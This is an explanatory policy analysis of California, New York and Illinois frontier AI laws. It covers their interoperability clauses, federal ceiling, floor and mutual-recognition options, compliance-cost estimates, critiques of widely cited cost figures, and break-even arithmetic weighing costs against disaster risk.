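All three state laws include an "interoperability" clause that lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, the basic steps are the same in each state. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates state law.

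Each state's agency decides what counts as equivalent. California's Office of Emergency Services "may" designate a standard, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York's office has the same discretion. Neither clause gives developers a way to force a decision. Illinois's agency "shall" designate a standard, but only once a federal standard meets the conditions.

In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still owe both states its framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The text published by the New York State Senate would also require the developer to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original. This keeps New York informed with almost no extra work for the developer.

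Under the Illinois clause, which is broader and stricter than those in California and New York, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the standard. But the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. If Congress copied SB 53 word for word, the result would presumably qualify in California but not in Illinois, because it would lack audits. Its 15-day reporting deadline would probably disqualify it in New York too. To replace incident reporting in all three states, a federal standard would need something close to a 72-hour deadline and yearly audits.

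The clauses apply to guidance documents as well as laws, so the federal standard apparently doesn't have to be binding. A state could designate voluntary federal guidance, and a developer that chose to rely on it could then face a state penalty for not following it. This might give some force to the standards the White House is writing under its accord with AI companies, if those standards cover incident reports.

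Morrison Foerster points out that the clauses may also help the state laws survive preemption challenges. Even if a federal law doesn't mention state rules, a court can find "implied" preemption if a company can't obey both or if the state rule obstructs what Congress intended. The court has less reason to find a conflict if the state already accepts the federal standard. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly displaces state law.

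### A federal ceiling, a federal floor or mutual recognition

A federal ceiling would stop states from going beyond the federal rule. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have set such a ceiling for three years. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

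This was a better offer than the one Congress had considered the year before. In 2025 the House backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without any federal safety rules to replace them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump's order that December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The order did not stop the three frontier laws, though Dunne credits it with helping to narrow AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas.

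Dunne also argues that the June draft would have been more burdensome than the European rules, because it required outside assessment while European manufacturers may certify their own products. That comparison is misleading for frontier models. The AI Act's self-certification rules are for high-risk systems, whereas the Code generally requires outside evaluators for the models the draft covered.

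Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Part of the difficulty is deciding which state laws a ceiling displaces. A duty to publish a safety framework clearly targets model development, but a duty to report an incident involving a released model, or a law protecting whistleblowers, might not. Companies and states would probably have spent much of the three years arguing about the phrase in court. Three years is also a long time to suspend state experiments, because the largest training runs would be 27 to 125 times as big by the end if training compute kept growing by a factor of three to five each year.

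A federal floor sets national minimum duties and leaves states free to require more. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main federal bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. A floor protects people in the 47 states without a frontier law, and it keeps Illinois's audits in place if Congress passes a weaker law. On its own, though, it adds federal duties to the state ones. Whether companies would file more reports or fewer would depend on how willingly the states used their interoperability clauses.

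Mutual recognition would leave the separate laws in place but let compliance with one count as compliance with another. Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham proposed a version in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, a developer that agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements would have counted as meeting the bill's publication duties. But the bill would also have shielded developers that met those duties from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly. Mutual recognition doesn't require a liability shield, and drafters should keep the two separate. They should also copy New York's rule on sending duplicates, or a state could accept a European filing that its officials never see.

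For the three existing laws, recognition could start with one incident report form and one secure website that delivers it to all four recipients. Each state requires its agency to set up a way of receiving incident reports, and the required contents are the same. The agencies could probably agree to this without new legislation.

Congress could build on this by creating one federal incident report that goes automatically to any state with a reporting law, and by preempting only the duty to file the same facts again. That would remove most of the real duplication without affecting audits, whistleblower protection or a state's power to investigate. It wouldn't satisfy companies that object to the strictness of the state duties rather than the number of jurisdictions imposing them. No federal fix is close, either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached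 the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

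## Estimating compliance costs and weighing them against harm avoided

The cost figures repeated most often in debates over frontier AI bills come from research on privacy rules, European product regulation and self-driving vehicles. No large frontier developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with the state laws. A drafter therefore has to estimate the cost from the duties a bill imposes, then ask how much harm the law would have to prevent to justify it.

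### Building an estimate

The usual method starts with a list of duties. For each one, the analyst estimates how many extra hours of staff time it will require, multiplies them by an hourly cost, and adds the cost of anything the company has to buy. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used this method to produce an estimate for the European Commission. Only extra hours count, because work that a company would have done without the law isn't a cost of the law.

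Suppose the $2 billion laboratory from the earlier examples had to meet the legal duties imposed by all three states at once. Its own staff cost $250 an hour, equivalent to the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for specialist testers. Outside lawyers charge $1,000 an hour and auditors $400. Every number in the table is invented, though the state fees follow the earlier example of $300,000 for each office.

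| Item | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing documents (3,000 hours, then 1,500) | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| Outside lawyers (500 hours, then 200) | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Auditor (2,500 hours) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Staff time for the audit (1,000 hours, then 800) | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Incident reports (400 hours) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| New York and Illinois fees | $600,000 | $600,000 |
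| Total | $3,200,000 | $2,475,000 |

The laboratory would spend 0.16% of its revenue on compliance in the first year and about 0.12% in later years. An estimate that counts only paperwork would leave out more than three-quarters of the first-year total. Nearly half of that total comes from Illinois's audit and fee.

The auditor's fee is the least certain cost, because nobody will know the market price until developers start buying audits for Illinois's 2028 deadline. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, expect longer reviews to cost more, and expect reviews to take longer if the relevant records are scattered across many teams. Senior managers also have to negotiate terms, and lawyers have to monitor what the reviewer sees. A company can reduce these costs by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by checking its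 own compliance first.

The table leaves out the cost of delay. Suppose a new model would add $400 million a year to the laboratory's sales, half of it profit. Releasing the model two weeks late would cost nearly $8 million in lost profit, more than the direct costs of the first two years combined. The state laws should rarely cause such a delay, but even a one-in-ten chance each year would have an expected cost of about $800,000 a year. Audits can also cause delay. In the more thorough reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas, though the cheapest review involves no such delay.

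Compliance can also take safety researchers away from research. If they did half of the first year's document work, they would spend 1,500 hours on it, which is about 2% of a 40-person safety team's time but 15% of a five-person team's. Some of those hours would go to safety work that is useful even if no statute requires it, such as deciding which capabilities are dangerous.

### Which costs anyone can measure

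A developer can measure compliance fees and invoices exactly, and staff hours fairly well if people log them. Delay caused by compliance is harder to measure, because a company may hold back a model for several reasons at once. Nobody can measure what researchers would have discovered if they hadn't been moved to compliance work.

Outsiders can see very little of what companies spend on compliance. Wu and Liu (2023) point out in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* that accounting standards don't require companies to disclose compliance costs separately unless they are material, and that companies usually record spending on engineers who answer regulators' questions as research and development. Legislatures' fiscal analyses don't supply the missing figures either, because they mainly estimate what a bill will cost the government.

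In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The warning doesn't include an estimate of what it costs to write a safety framework, but the filing's length gives some idea of how much careful legal writing a large developer can afford. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

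States could get much better estimates of compliance costs at low cost. An agency could ask each large developer to record the hours it spends on each duty for a year and submit the totals confidentially. Because the bills cover so few companies, the results would be close to a complete survey.

### Official estimates and three language models

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) prepared a detailed official cost estimate for California's privacy agency in August 2024. Their *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* covers draft privacy rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the think tank AEI, explains how they reached their figures.

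After talking to people in industry, the economists estimated that a business would spend 120 hours on risk assessments in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage across office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per business. For automated decisions, they relied on their own judgment and estimated 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time, or $21,874 to $32,810. They assumed that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. The statewide first-year total was about $3.4 billion, including $2 billion for cybersecurity audits.

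That total can't be used to estimate the cost of a frontier law. The rules applied to as many as 52,326 businesses, few of which build AI models, and the agency narrowed them before adopting them in July 2025, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval*. The wage used in the estimate is also far too low for a frontier laboratory.

A federal estimate comes much closer. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a quarterly survey of companies with very large models or computing clusters. It expected up to 15 respondents to spend 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. But 15 was the maximum, and if only five companies responded, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

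Trade associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At 333 hours per company, that is at least $1,700 an hour, so the estimate must be based on far more work. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Rinehart then asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours themselves.

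| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal AI survey | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

He concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden. The first-year results support this only weakly, since ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figure for the federal survey and mostly below it for automated decisions. The evidence is stronger for recurring costs, where all three models' estimates were above the official ones. For risk assessments, the official range was 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and the other two models estimated 150 to 240.

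Agreement between the models is weak evidence, though, because they learned from much of the same text and none has done compliance work. Rinehart called the estimates "heroic" and offered them as a gut check. The official numbers also deserve caution. He cites a federal review that found one burden estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

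His ten-year totals look wrong. He used the official figures to put the cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine add up to $486 million to $765 million, and discounting future costs would lower that further. His total for automated decisions is also about nine times too high, as if he had multiplied by ten years twice.

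### The hours estimate for the RAISE Act

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) applied the same method to the RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. One of the estimates appears to come from *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a shared conversation with Anthropic's Claude labeled "user-generated and unverified", which gives 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year.

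At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $315,000 to $420,000, less than 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. At the $250 used above, it costs $525,000 to $700,000, slightly more than 0.1%.

Claude's arithmetic is wrong. The first-year items add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 hours. The recurring items add up to 800 to 1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600, roughly 50% higher.

The list also includes work that New York no longer requires. Claude allowed 300 to 400 first-year hours for a yearly audit, but legislators had dropped the audit by the B version of the bill, according to *AI Audits*, a research memo comparing state bills with European rules. Claude allowed another 200 to 250 hours for a whistleblower program, which the final law also lacks. Without those two items, the total falls to between 1,400 and 1,950 hours. But the list leaves out two things the final law requires: summaries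 of internal-use risk and a report with each new model.

The estimate also excludes outside fees, delay and the cost of running safety tests, so it is best treated as an illustration of scale. Even if it were ten times too low, the company would spend at most $4.2 million at $150 an hour, which is less than 1% of $500 million. That is also small compared with the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run at the compute threshold, which excludes staff and earlier experiments.

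### Where the "17 percent" comes from

Much larger figures circulate in public debate. In a Fortune opinion piece, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) wrote that compliance adds "approximately 17 percent overhead" to the expense of AI systems. They attributed the figure to industry estimates, but it almost certainly comes from Renda and colleagues, who were working for the European Commission.

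A study described by Wu and Liu estimated the cost of complying with five requirements in the first draft of Europe's AI Act: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy. It assumed an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated compliance costs of €29,277 a year, about 17% of the development cost.

Mueller soon used the 17% figure without its conditions in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a Center for Data Innovation press release whose total covered far more than the draft law did. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which it had assumed were about 10% of the total. Even for those systems, the full 17% applied only if a company did not already meet any of the requirements. Correcting for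 the 10% alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.

Mueller defended his work in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that the dispute depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk and that his figure included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff replied that including this cost would be misleading because most of the companies already had such systems. Mueller was right that nobody knew the share in 2021, but that is a reason to give a range. The Commission's impact assessment put the added cost at only 6% to 10% of investment in high-risk systems, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

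*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites the figure, giving it as "up to 17%" and correctly tying it to the European law. Richardson and Tanenblatt left out both the "up to" and the fact that the figure refers to the European law.

None of this concerns frontier developers. A percentage calculated for a €170,000 product can't be applied to a $70 million training run, because the cost of writing a document doesn't rise 400-fold with the cost of the model. At 17%, compliance would cost nearly $12 million, while the €29,277 from which that percentage was calculated is only about 0.05% of the cost of the run. It is better to compare the cost of the actual duties with total investment in the model, as The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) did for general-purpose models.

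Richardson and Tanenblatt open their Fortune piece with PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that they say budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules, paid more than $344,000 per project, and later closed. Their source is an analysis by Wu and Liu, but the projects it describes were in China, Europe and Japan. The $10,000 was the budget for one European city, where the final cost was $200,000, and the $344,000 is an average across deployments. Richardson and Tanenblatt also credit the analysis to Harvard Kennedy School researchers, but Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer, and Liu was its chief executive and has a Harvard degree in public administration.

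PerceptIn planned for 20 days of staff time in the European city and used 400, because every answer it gave led officials to ask more questions. A company publishing its own framework doesn't face that problem, but one seeking approval to release a model might, particularly if the regulator has no written standard for when to stop asking.

### Fixed costs and small companies

Paperwork is a greater burden for small companies because a framework takes about as long to write for a small laboratory as for a large one. Another widely quoted figure comes from a simulation Wu and Liu used to illustrate this, with a hypothetical start-up that had $2 million in revenue and $200,000 in fixed compliance costs. When they tripled the fixed costs to $600,000, the start-up's operating margin fell from 13% to −7%, while the margin of a "tech giant" fell only from 22% to 20%.

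The tech giant in the simulation has revenue of $20 million. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million, 25 times as much, and the extra $400,000 would be 0.08% of revenue for a company of that size. The simulation correctly shows how fixed costs work, but all the companies in it are too small for the frontier laws' main duties to apply.

The start-up in the earlier comparison, with $50 million in revenue, is in California's lighter tier, which has no framework, audit or state fee. If its remaining duties took 200 hours, it would spend $50,000, or 0.1% of its revenue. The $3.2 million estimate, by contrast, would be 6.4% of its revenue, which could easily determine whether the company survives. Nearly all other start-ups would spend nothing, since they don't train frontier models.

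The burden is still uneven among the companies that remain. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.64% of it on compliance, 40 times the share that a developer with $20 billion would spend. That is a real disadvantage, though probably too small to make any company avoid growing. It would matter more if legislators lowered the revenue threshold. Homewood and colleagues warn that some review costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so even the simplest audit may be too expensive for a small company.

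### Whether large developers gain

Economists have long known that a company can profit from a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more. Critics suspect the leading AI developers of wanting such rules, and the developers' support for the state laws gives that suspicion some basis. OpenAI, for instance, backs the states' shared approach as "reverse federalism", a route to a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

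Anthropic has asked for the laws to exempt start-ups, whereas developers that wanted to burden start-ups would presumably want the laws to cover them. An exemption could still help incumbents if it persuaded start-ups to stay small, but avoiding a cost of 0.64% of revenue is a weak incentive not to grow.

Large rivals that used to publish little have more to lose. A developer that already has a good framework and regular system cards might spend $2 million a year on the new duties, while one starting from nothing might spend $5 million. The first company's $3 million advantage would be small for companies that spend billions on computing. It might gain more from no longer having to worry that a competitor will skip safety disclosures to release sooner, which the law is meant to prevent.

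Foreign competitors could gain as well. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) notes that the act's wording could cover Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, but that New York has no practical way to get records or penalties from a developer with no American presence. Only developers within reach of American courts would then bear the cost, though at a few million dollars a year it won't decide who leads in AI.

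The suspicion of self-interest is much better founded for rules that require approval before release. If getting a license took six months and a team of fifty people, a company with a large legal department and friends in government would have an advantage worth far more than $3 million. A developer that supports licensing therefore deserves closer questioning about its motives than one that supports publishing a report, although a self-interested company can still be right about the risk.

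### The break-even probability

A cost of a few million dollars may be affordable and still be a waste. A break-even calculation asks how much the law has to reduce the chance of a disaster to pay for itself. If the law costs C a year and the disaster would cost H, the necessary cut in the yearly probability is

C ÷ H.

Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year, which is somewhat more than the estimate above to allow for European duties and an occasional short delay. The total is $50 million a year.

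| Cost of the disaster | Necessary cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000 |
| $1 trillion | 0.005 points, or 1 in 20,000 |

The same calculation can include deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 50 deaths would count as about $650 million, fairly close to the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as equally catastrophic.

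To justify its costs by preventing disasters that only just meet the statutory definition, a law would have to cut the yearly chance of one by five percentage points, and that chance would have to be above 5% to begin with. Losses on that scale do happen. *AI Audits* cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. But it is hard to believe that published frameworks and incident reports would prevent one such event every 20 years. The economic case for these laws therefore depends mostly on much larger disasters, such as an engineered pandemic.

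A law that costs $50 million a year breaks even on a $100 billion disaster if it cuts the annual chance of one by 0.05 percentage points. If the chance without the law was 1% a year, the law has to remove a twentieth of it. If it was 0.1%, the law has to remove half, which is a lot to expect from disclosure. Below 0.05%, the law can't break even on that disaster alone, even if it eliminates the risk. But the benefits from different disasters add up. Cutting the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year, and cutting the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.04 points is worth $40 million, so together they would cover the cost.

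If a licensing system cost each of the ten developers $100 million a year in delayed sales, the total would be $1 billion a year. To justify that cost, the system would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a full percentage point, 20 times the reduction needed to justify requiring published frameworks. Licensing might achieve this because, unlike a published framework, it can stop a dangerous release.

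### A probability nobody can measure

No AI model has caused a disaster on this scale, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Waiting for one wouldn't help much, because a 1% annual rate would mean about one disaster a century, too few for officials to detect a fall to 0.95%.

Expert opinion differs too much to settle how large the risk is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The typical "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record of predictions, gave about 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but barely changed their estimates.

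The law's effect on risk is a second unknown. As an example, assume a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, 40% of that risk comes from failures an outside check could reveal, the law reveals 30% of those failures, and developers fix half of what it reveals. The law then removes 6% of the risk, or 0.06 percentage points, and passes the cost-benefit test. If it reveals only 20% of the failures, it removes 0.04 points and fails, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell 20% from 30%.

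Supporters tend to respond by assuming a larger disaster. If the loss would be $10 trillion, cutting its probability by one in 200,000 is enough to justify the law's cost, and few people would confidently deny that a law could do that. Supporters can also point out that Anthropic itself warns investors that its technology could put humanity at risk, as Mills reports. But the same reasoning would justify licensing, a pause or almost anything else, so a drafter can't use it to choose between them. The warning to investors doesn't supply the missing probability either, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

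Opponents tend to treat a benefit that nobody can measure as if it were zero. Agencies can unintentionally encourage this when they give only the costs in dollars, because readers tend to remember the figure. For its privacy rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) put the costs at $3.4 billion but described the benefits only in words, saying it couldn't find the information to "reliably quantify the benefits to consumers".

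A better argument against the laws is that they would hardly change the risk, however large it is. Rinehart made a version of this argument about the RAISE Act. He argued that the real danger of AI-assisted weapons lies in access to dangerous materials, and that training a model to refuse can't reliably prevent misuse. If he is right, even a very high probability of disaster wouldn't justify the law. The argument has some force for biological and chemical weapons, but much less for cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, because neither requires dangerous materials.

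Break-even arithmetic is more useful for comparing duties than for judging a whole law. If ten developers each spent 200 hours a year on summaries of internal-use risk, at $250 an hour, the total cost would be $500,000. The summaries would break even if they cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 200,000. Audits at $1.25 million each in the first year, including staff time, would cost the ten developers $12.5 million and would have to cut that chance by one in 8,000. The drafter then has to judge whether an audit does 25 times as much good as a set of confidential summaries that officials might not read. Two people can debate that productively even if one thinks catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than the other does.
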